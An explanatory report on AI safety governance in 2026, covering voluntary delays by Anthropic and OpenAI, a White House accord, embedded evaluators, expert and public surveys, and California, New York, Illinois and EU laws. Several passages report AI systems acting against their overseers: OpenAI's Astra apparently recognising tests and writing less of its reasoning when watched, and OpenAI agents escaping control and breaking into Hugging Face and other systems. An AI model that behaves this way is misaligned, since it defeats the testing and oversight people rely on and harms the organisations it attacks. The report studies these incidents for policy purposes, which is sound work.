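| Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, November | No incident, according to Anthropic | At least six weeks, until January | The dates come from Anthropic | Google released its fourth Gemini 4 model on November 18 |

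In August, two rival developers paused at the same time, which is close to what a common rule would achieve. But they paused because both had recently had accidents, and neither had agreed to wait for the other. OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28 and began releasing Astra six days later.

That release is a strong example of a company going ahead under uncertainty. According to 80,000 Hours, outside testers found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone would read it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway. The testers hadn't found the model dangerous, so the decision wasn't necessarily reckless, but it placed the burden of proof on those who wanted to wait.

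By contrast, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests, Reuters reported on September 28, citing the Wall Street Journal. The decision probably cost the company revenue, since a finished model can earn money immediately, and it came while Google was preparing to release a series of competing models.

Anthropic has resumed the outside hacking tests it halted, under new controls. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that the company blamed itself for relying on the test environment as the only barrier between its models and real systems. This is how a company should learn from an accident, and Anthropic did it without needing a law. The fix was also in Anthropic's interest, since another break-in would have embarrassed the company and perhaps led to lawsuits.

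### The delay that nobody outside can see

The November delay is the only decision in the table that didn't follow an accident or a bad test result. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 that the company had moved the start of pretraining from November to January to improve security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he said the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by then. Dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to work such as security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are following them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continue and will make up for part of the lost time.

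Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The company had released the models Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post, asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay happened, since nobody outside saw the original schedule and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. But the post also notes that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in October, in the prospectus for its sale of shares, which described a delay of more than a month to protect model weights from theft. The prospectus is the best evidence that this voluntary delay happened, because companies can face legal penalties for false statements in one.

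Amodei calls six weeks substantial because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, but it seems less so given how fast Anthropic now works. METR estimated this autumn that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. At that pace, a year that included six weeks without progress would still produce as much improvement as about 92 weeks at the earlier rate.

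The company's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though Tech Trenches notes that the company was joining a stock index that day, which forced some funds to buy its shares. The rise is weak evidence that investors reward caution, but it counts against the idea that pressure from investors always prevents it.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control that companies agree to when they sign. Each company must monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator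 checks it again, and an independent board committee oversees the whole system.

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty. It also doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could therefore both keep their promises even if one hired a more lenient auditor than the other.

Unlike the 2023 commitments, the accord has a timetable. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. They also committed to having minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" for their board committees to meet by then. Anyone can ask in January whether a company has named its auditor, but it will be harder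 to tell whether the standards are any good, because they are internal.

In early December, these deadlines had not yet passed. Anthropic was already working with METR and the consulting firm Accenture as outside evaluators. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI had signed agreements with four organizations and said the agreements supported its commitments under the accord.

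Government testers also examine some models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute. In July 2025, the US center worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, a program that uses a computer on a person's behalf. The center found two flaws and combined them with another trick to build an attack that worked about half the time and could have let someone take remote control of the systems the agent was using. No law required OpenAI to invite the testers, but doing so made its customers safer.

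In June 2026, Trump ordered a voluntary system under which officials examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If ARI is right that the administration was regularly preventing releases by August, the system may be less voluntary than it sounds, and some developers that seemed to delay releases by choice may have done so because the government required it.

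### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 12, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators desks, badges, company computers and direct access to staff. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observed that the promise should be watched, and that Anthropic made any real slowdown depend on others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly promised to match Anthropic's offer with "employee-like access". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, the embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan would check whether a company follows the safety practices it claims to follow, and would report incidents.

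Anthropic carried out most of its promise within five weeks. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six METR researchers received laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of the company's own risk assessors. Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of how the models are built. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can remove information in a few categories defined in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Within weeks, the arrangement had produced a public estimate that Anthropic was developing models twice as fast as a year earlier. A company might have preferred to keep that finding quiet, because it drew calls for regulation.

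OpenAI's version, announced on November 16, is much narrower. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developer. METR will study the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by being rewarded for results. Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will mainly help the company's own researchers understand what happens inside models during training.

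Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's team can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches the team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which gives an engineer who wants to report an ignored warning reason to hesitate. OpenAI can also withhold information for security or commercial reasons, though it has agreed not to do so merely because a finding is unfavorable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

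In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the program but points out that none of the four projects checks whether the company follows its own safety practices, which is an embedded evaluator's main job. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replies that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. That may happen, since a second Transluce project with broader access is due in early 2027. For now, the program is useful but falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive promised.

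### Whether competition or reputation decides

Good evidence supports the claim that competition weakens developers' promises. Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote rules that let them loosen their precautions in response to what rivals do. When Anthropic delayed its next model, Google had just released four. Altman and OpenAI's president responded to the delay within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people AI could become, but they did not respond with a delay of their own. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that one firm's slowdown can lead others to slow down if the commitment is credible. Anthropic's delay is a weak test of that idea because rivals can't verify it and Anthropic can end it whenever it chooses.

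Competition doesn't explain every case in which a developer falls short of its promises. OpenAI may have limited its evaluators partly to protect trade secrets from rivals, but a monopoly could also want to hide embarrassing messages. Companies have also sometimes given up an advantage. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost a large part of a lead of several months. If he is right, a company can restrain itself for longer than a few weeks, although the estimate of the lost lead is his own.

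Reputation can influence developers through hiring as well as sales. In Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic. He says those companies then usually became much more interested in the practice. Zvi suspects that some applicants name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, but their answers would put pressure on the other companies either way. Altman's quick promise to match the evaluators and the weaker program that followed both fit this account, because outsiders notice an announcement more easily than the terms of access.

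Fear of accidents has also restrained developers, but mostly after something went wrong. Four of the five decisions in the table followed a break-in, an escape or a worrying test. Such restraint comes too late if the first accident is a catastrophe. It is also uneven, because a company that has just had an accident has more reason to stop than one that took the same risk and got lucky.

Both forces would probably have helped in the story of the engineer who didn't check the connection, because the check takes little effort and an accident would embarrass the company. They would have done less for the managers whose rival was four days from release, because hurrying had a certain advantage and only risked embarrassment. Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He has a commercial reason to want rivals under the same rules, but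 the record of his own company's promise to pause supports his claim.

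## What experts and the public say in surveys

Many people share Amodei's doubts about self-regulation. In a survey in late 2025, specialists in AI risk held governments as well as developers responsible for preventing harm. In US polls in 2026, most people wanted safety rules or slower development. No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so nobody can check how well these people can predict one. Their answers still show which human causes worry them most and how much support a law might have.

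### How the expert panel worked

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, held in three rounds between September and November 2025. About 79% of the experts completed all three. The survey used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions several times. After each round, members see the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and can change their own answers. This lets them correct a misunderstanding or accept a good argument without knowing how eminent its author is.

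To join the panel, a person needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research on AI governance and risk. The researchers invited 826 people from their own database or on the recommendation of other participants, and 163 of them took part. The other panel members came through a public sign-up form and professional networks. Almost half of the panel worked at universities, and only nine members worked at frontier AI companies.

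People who worry about AI are probably more willing to fill in a long survey about its dangers. Suppose the one in five invited experts who took part put the chance of some disaster at 21%, and the rest would have said 5%. The average for everyone invited would be only about 8%.

The panel considered the 24 risk categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, and each expert rated only those they claimed to know about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democracy worldwide. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments add no new precautions against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

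### Which risks worried the panel most

The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm under business as usual. The table shows the two risks with the highest chances and four others that involve the decisions of developers, attackers or governments.

| Risk | Experts who claimed to know about it | Chance of catastrophic harm, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
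|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 18% | 11% |
| Misalignment | 125 | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Governance failure | 155 | About 14% | 5–10% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers deliberate misuse, while "competitive dynamics" covers races in which developers or countries release unsafe systems. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 15% to 28% for misuse and 12% to 22% for competitive dynamics, so the results don't firmly rank one above the other. None of the 24 categories is for a developer's carelessness. The engineer who didn't check the internet connection could fit under several, so the results don't show whether experts fear negligence more or less than malice.

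One anonymous expert in the study estimated a 40% chance that governance failure, meaning laws and oversight too weak to keep up with AI, would lead to catastrophic harm under business as usual. The expert argued that governance failure directly causes other dangers, especially racing and unsafe releases.

### What the percentages include

The categories overlap because "dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or an accident. If a terrorist used AI to design a disease, the attack would belong in both of the first two rows of the table. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the percentages into one overall figure. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if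 the risks were independent, but 10% if all 18 described the same disaster.

Some harms that few people would picture as a catastrophe also meet the financial threshold. One expert wrote that AI financial scams already cost more than $20 billion a year, which would add up to $100 billion over the five years. Another pointed out that a million software engineers who earned $100,000 each would meet the threshold by being out of work for a year, even in a future that was good for most people. The 21% for weapons and cyberattacks therefore also covers outcomes that meet the financial threshold but kill fewer than a million people.

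Even with mitigations, the panel gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm. These risks include toxic content and AI systems that work less well for some groups of people. The numbers seem high for harm defined as at least a million deaths or $100 billion. Some experts may have assigned a few percentage points to the catastrophic level because they couldn't rule it out. One expert wondered how much bias there was in suggesting a round-number shift like 5–10%.

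Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates, of 0.01–0.35% by 2030, though these are for catastrophes that kill at least 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) do. That record is a reason to take superforecasters seriously, but they earned it on more ordinary events, so it doesn't prove that they are right about an unprecedented disaster.

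### How much the panel expected precautions to help

The experts thought mitigations would reduce all 24 risks. With mitigations, their estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics fell by more than half, from about 17% to 7%, while their estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks fell by a little less than half. This pattern is consistent with precautions working better on competing companies than on determined attackers. One expert thought developers could ease competition with a little coordination, for instance by forming a mutual insurance company and using it to police each other, but was less sure that countries could do the same.

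These figures are not estimates of what a law would achieve, because the scenario's one-sentence description included voluntary efforts by companies and left each expert to imagine the measures. An expert who pictured strict licensing and one who pictured better filters may both have lowered their estimates by ten points. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which measures would work or what they would cost.

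### Whom the experts held responsible

The panel also rated how responsible seven kinds of people and organizations are for addressing each risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. Developers of general-purpose AI had a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies as a group. Members of the public who don't use AI but are exposed to its effects mostly got 2 or 3, although the panel considered them and AI users the most vulnerable. Suppliers of computing power and data also got fairly low ratings.

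Several experts explained why they wouldn't leave safety to the developers. One wrote that incentives push developers to "underinvest in safety, because of privatized profits but socialized harms". Another expected competition to make AI companies release models they privately knew would probably do great harm, and believed car and chemical companies had done the same with their products. In the terms used for the blackout stories, AI companies that did this would be reckless rather than negligent.

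Others objected to putting so much responsibility on developers or governments. One argued that if the law held knife makers more responsible than attackers, the makers would eventually sell only blunt knives and attackers would switch to clubs. Another said that calling regulators responsible for AI-assisted fraud is like calling judges responsible for crime, because a regulator's job is to make someone else deal with the danger.

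The second objection points to a problem with the question, because Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of duty, ability and causal influence. An expert could therefore give governments a 5 because they ought to act, while doubting that they could act well. The ratings are good evidence that specialists want governments involved, but weaker evidence that they expect governments to succeed.

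### Where the experts disagreed most

The experts agreed more about who should act than about how severe the dangers are. On severity, they disagreed most about how likely catastrophic harm is, especially for risks with no past cases to count, such as misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralization. On misalignment, one expert expected that by 2030 AI would reliably complete software tasks that take an engineer 40–80 hours, and feared that a misaligned system would use this ability in a sustained attack on critical infrastructure. Another replied that AI has no goals of its own, so any harm would come from human values built into the model.

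Better evidence could narrow disagreements of this kind, but it would help less with some disagreements about responsibility. Two experts might agree on what a computing supplier knew about a customer and still disagree about whether the supplier should share the blame for what the customer did.

The panel also did not agree on a single greatest concern. When all the experts chose up to three top concerns from the full list, 27% picked weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, and 24% picked power centralization, the second most common. A government following the panel's advice would therefore oversee developers without a clear indication of which danger to address first.

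### Earlier surveys of researchers

Estimates of catastrophic AI risk have long depended on who is surveyed. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a survey by Müller and Bostrom in 2012–2014 found that people in philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, at around 20%. People doing ordinary technical research put it at around 7%.

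For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett contacted 135 researchers in August 2020, mostly at leading AI safety and governance organizations, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five scenarios and "other". One scenario was a war that AI had made possible or worse. Another was deliberate misuse, excluding misuse in a war that would not have happened without AI.

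*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* found similar median probabilities for its five scenarios, but individual researchers disagreed considerably about which was most likely. The survey therefore gave little reason to prepare for misuse instead of misalignment, or the reverse. It assumed that a catastrophe would occur, so it couldn't show how likely one was. One of the researchers confirmed in an online discussion of the survey that it was not meant to cover remedies.

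For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett and colleagues invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to judge 50 precautions, and 51 replied. Of the respondents, 98% agreed that companies developing AGI should assess a model's risks before deploying it and let outsiders audit it. Such broad agreement makes an audit requirement easier to propose, but it can't show that audits work. Gujarat's compulsory pollution audits, for example, were unreliable while the plants chose and paid their own auditors.

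These surveys don't form a trend because each asked different people different questions. The closest to a repeated question is whether misuse or misalignment is the greater danger, and views on it seem to have changed little. Researchers in 2020 didn't clearly favor misuse over misalignment, and the 2025 panel's estimates for the two were only about four percentage points apart. The questions have changed more, since the 2023 survey asked what companies should do, while the 2025 panel also rated the responsibility of governments. The panel finished months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so its answers may be out of date.

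Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses a poll by the research group AI Impacts that asked about human extinction. Some critics say this focus on extinction distracts from harms AI already does, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Saeri and colleagues asked about both kinds of harm, so experts had to compare biased hiring software with engineered pandemics on one scale, which is partly why the percentages are hard to interpret.

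### What Americans want

The US public leans the same way as the experts. The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled American adults from September 24 to 28, 2026, while OpenAI's latest escape was in the news. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". Majorities in both parties said "too fast", with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, according to *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026).

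In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86% of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. On powerful AI, 47% wanted to slow development so that people could assess its safety, and 30% wanted to pause it for the same reason. Another 14% wanted to keep the current pace, and 5% wanted to speed up. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

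Question wording probably explains part of the difference between the 64% who said "too fast" and the 77% who wanted to slow down or pause. Quinnipiac's question presented waiting as a way to assess safety, and few people oppose assessing safety. Support might fall if a question mentioned a downside of waiting, such as a medical treatment arriving two years later.

The Quinnipiac poll did cover competitiveness, which opponents of regulation often say it would harm. In the poll, 81% would put safety ahead of staying in the lead on innovation, while 69% thought it important to keep competing with China. If everyone answered both questions, at least half the respondents must have held both views. Many Americans therefore seem to want the country to compete but to put safety first.

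Some people also support regulation for reasons other than preventing catastrophes. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that in an Associated Press-NORC poll, eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to prioritize protecting workers. A truck driver from Minnesota told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. A law on secure testing, the kind of regulation that AI risk specialists want most, would not protect his job, so it might disappoint him.

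The people who want rules have little trust in the politicians who would write them or the companies that would have to follow them. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the other poll, 23% trusted Democrats to handle AI better, 21% trusted Republicans, and 39% trusted neither party. Voters like these might prefer a law that has independent experts check the companies, though neither poll asked how they would choose those experts.

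## The first laws on frontier developers and their enforcement

California's SB 53 was the first US law on catastrophic AI risk to take effect. Since January 1, 2026, it has required large developers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules. It doesn't send independent experts into the companies, which voters who distrust both politicians and AI companies might want. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that start in 2027, and the European Union already had a stricter one.

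### How SB 53 works

SB 53 places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliates. According to AGORA's copy of the act, each must publish a framework that describes how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what precautions it then takes. The framework must also cover security against theft, the use of outside evaluators, and the risks of using models inside the company. The act sets no minimum for any of these.

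The state attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, or makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The act exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exemption for breaking the framework.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published in November by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Legislators who act early may lock in bad rules because AI changes so quickly, but waiting may leave society unprotected. SB 53 therefore relies on companies, which have much of the expertise, to design the precautions and disclose their evidence. Government bodies check the companies' claims, and what they learn helps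 legislators write better laws.

Suppose three companies run hacking tests. Company A promises in its framework to cut the test machines off from the internet, and its staff do so. Company B makes the same promise, but its staff forget. Company C promises only "appropriate precautions", and its staff leave the machines connected. B and C have taken the same risk, but only B has clearly broken the law. A company that fears a penalty can therefore protect itself by taking more care, as A did, or by promising less, as C did.

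A company can also weaken a promise it has made. If it makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. These terms would have allowed Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, for example.

Publication puts some pressure on Company C, because journalists, customers and job applicants can compare its vague framework with Company A's. But according to the act, the big developers already published frameworks before SB 53, so the main change for them is that breaking a promise can now lead to a fine.

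### Four laws compared

The table compares SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. The last column is an interpretation of which human causes each duty addresses.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | SB 315 | EU AI Act | Human causes addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, many duties from 2028 | August 2025, fines from August 2026 | — |
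| Models covered | More than 10^26 training operations | More than 10^26 training operations | Above a computing threshold | Presumed above 10^25 training operations | — |
| Revenue at which the heaviest duties apply | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | No minimum | — |
| Precautions | Company follows its own framework | Company follows its own framework | Company follows its own framework, from 2028 | Company must assess and reduce systemic risks | Misuse, negligence and recklessness |
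| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 | Not required by the act itself | Negligence and recklessness |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Without undue delay | Negligence, by spreading lessons |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Recklessness and competitive pressure, if the penalty exceeds the gain from hurrying |

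California's computing total includes the computing power used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the original training run, but not the power used to answer questions. By January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions.

New York's legislature first passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act that would have banned releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed that ban and brought the law close to California's. They kept a shorter reporting deadline than California's and put an office in the state's financial regulator in charge of overseeing developers.

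### Audits in Illinois and rules for auditors

Illinois was the first state to require outside safety audits, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Each year from 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor with expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflict of interest. The auditor judges whether the developer substantially complies with the act and whether its internal controls work. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report, according to National Law Review.

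An audit like this could catch Company B before it had an accident. It would do less about Company C, whose staff had followed a weak framework. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as Gujarat's polluting plants did before the experiment there. The ban on financial conflicts may not stop an auditor from wanting to be hired again.

Two California measures deal with auditors directly. The 2025 draft of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enroll with the state and given the public a way to report misconduct by auditors. An early version of SB 813 would have had the state approve private bodies to certify developers, and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. That protection would give developers a strong reason to seek certification and to look for the most lenient certifier. Neither draft would have required developers to hire an auditor.

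### The European approach

The EU's law comes closest to setting a minimum safety standard. A developer of a model with systemic risk must test it for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The law imposes these duties directly, so a developer can't avoid them by writing a vague framework. But the duties are broad, and a code of practice published in July 2025 supplies most of the detail. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign.

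The European Commission can request information from a developer and fine it for refusing or answering falsely. It can also test models itself and order developers to restrict, withdraw or recall them. A fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $300 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation of SB 53.

But the EU's law applies mainly to models that companies sell or offer in Europe, and it excludes most research and testing before a model goes on the market. The model behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face was an internal research model. If a model like that attacked a target in Europe during a test before release, the law probably would not cover the attack.

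### The blackout under SB 53

SB 53 would do little about the man with a grudge, because his attack falls outside the act's definition of a catastrophic risk. A developer's framework therefore doesn't have to address attacks like his, though the developer's filters may stop some of them anyway.

If the company promised in its framework to isolate hacking tests, it broke the law when its engineer didn't check the connection. Otherwise, it may have complied. Either way, once the company discovered that its model had shut down the grid, it would have 24 hours to tell the authorities, because people without heat in January are in imminent danger. Under the usual 15-day deadline, it could wait until the nine-day blackout was over. Reporting within 24 hours could save lives, since the grid's engineers would learn the cause while they were still trying to restore power.

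The managers who knew about the connection have less to fear from the act than from an ordinary lawsuit over 300 deaths. If they thought releasing the model a week earlier was worth $20 million to the company, a $1 million fine wouldn't change their minds, even if it were certain. The smallest company with these duties takes in $1 million of revenue in about 18 hours.

The act may help more by protecting employees who warn of danger. If an employee who handles the risk of serious incidents reports a substantial danger to a manager or the attorney general, the developer can't punish them for it. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and normally share its reports with directors every quarter. If a fired employee shows that their report contributed to the firing, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. A court can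 also order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues.

But these protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing such risks. A programmer in another department who noticed the open connection would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI aren't employees of those companies, so they don't seem to be covered either.

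None of the three state laws requires a developer's rivals to wait, which would help most with competitive pressure. The legislators who wrote them, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, seem to recognize this. In September 2026, they asked the leading companies to negotiate a common pace of development that outsiders would verify. KTVU reports that the legislators expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. Their plan would be voluntary, so it would have the same weakness as the companies' earlier promises.

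### The first alleged breach

A developer was first publicly accused of violating SB 53 about five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk under its own framework. At that level, the framework calls for special safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

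OpenAI replied that a model needs those safeguards only if it can also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't do. The company conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous", as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026). It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-term independence and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. Nathan Calvin of Encode, another advocacy group, who had read the documents, didn't find them ambiguous.

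The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no outcome had become public by early December. The dispute was about what OpenAI had meant by its own sentence. A judge would have to interpret a document that OpenAI wrote and had tried to clarify in a safety report on the day of the release. Other developers will have little reason to write precisely if judges accept such clarifications. They may write more clearly or promise less if judges instead read ambiguous wording against the company that wrote it.

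Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. His complaint also shows that the law partly works, because outsiders could compare a published promise with a published safety report and accuse the company within days. They couldn't have checked a promise about something the company kept private, such as how it isolates its tests.

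### California's suit against OpenAI

The largest enforcement case so far makes two claims, both under general laws much older than modern AI rather than under SB 53. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. His lawsuit is the first by a state specifically over these cyberattacks, according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*.

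The first claim is brought under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI let its agents enter other organizations' computers without permission and misled the public about how safely it tests its models. According to CBS News, Bonta says OpenAI assured the public that it tested under strict controls and constant oversight, although it had warned about AI cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The assurances support the accusation of deception, and the warnings help the state argue that the company knew the danger.

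The second claim is public nuisance, which means interfering with a right that a whole community shares, as when a factory pollutes a town's air. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, in California's view, the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. A court would weigh the danger of the activity against its benefits, much as it would in a negligence case.

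OpenAI had disclosed 27 losses of control but allegedly admitted to more than 80. That gap could support the deception claim if OpenAI had led people to think its disclosures were complete. Otherwise, publishing a partial list isn't necessarily deceptive. According to Mint, OpenAI published a policy on September 16 of disclosing such incidents even when it was unsure of their significance, so any failure to disclose them after that date is harder to defend.

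The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. Bonta's office served a subpoena on September 30, and the complaint describes the response as "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). His office says the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg", in a statement quoted in Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). But the state also says OpenAI told investigators about the 80 incidents.

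### What the state wants, and what OpenAI answers

California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, remove the danger, return money it gained improperly, and give up any profits from the violations. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law.

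The size of those penalties depends on what the court counts as a violation. The two defendants would owe $400,000 in total if each of 80 incidents is one violation, or $88 million if each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face's investigators recovered is one. Neither amount would threaten a company of OpenAI's size, so the orders and the claim on its profits matter more.

OpenAI objects to being singled out. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that since the attack the company has published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a system for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. He said OpenAI would keep working with Bonta's office on safety standards for the whole industry.

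Several companies can be negligent at once, so accidents at other companies don't show that OpenAI was careful. TheWrap reports that Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic. But OpenAI's complaint raises a practical problem. The state's most striking number came from OpenAI's own count, and companies may prefer not to keep such counts if they lead to lawsuits.

No court has ruled on any of the allegations. One difficulty for the state is that the July attack mainly harmed one company, while a public nuisance has to affect a community or a considerable number of people. The complaint tries to meet this objection by arguing that anything that relies on a computer or an internet connection could be at risk in the future.

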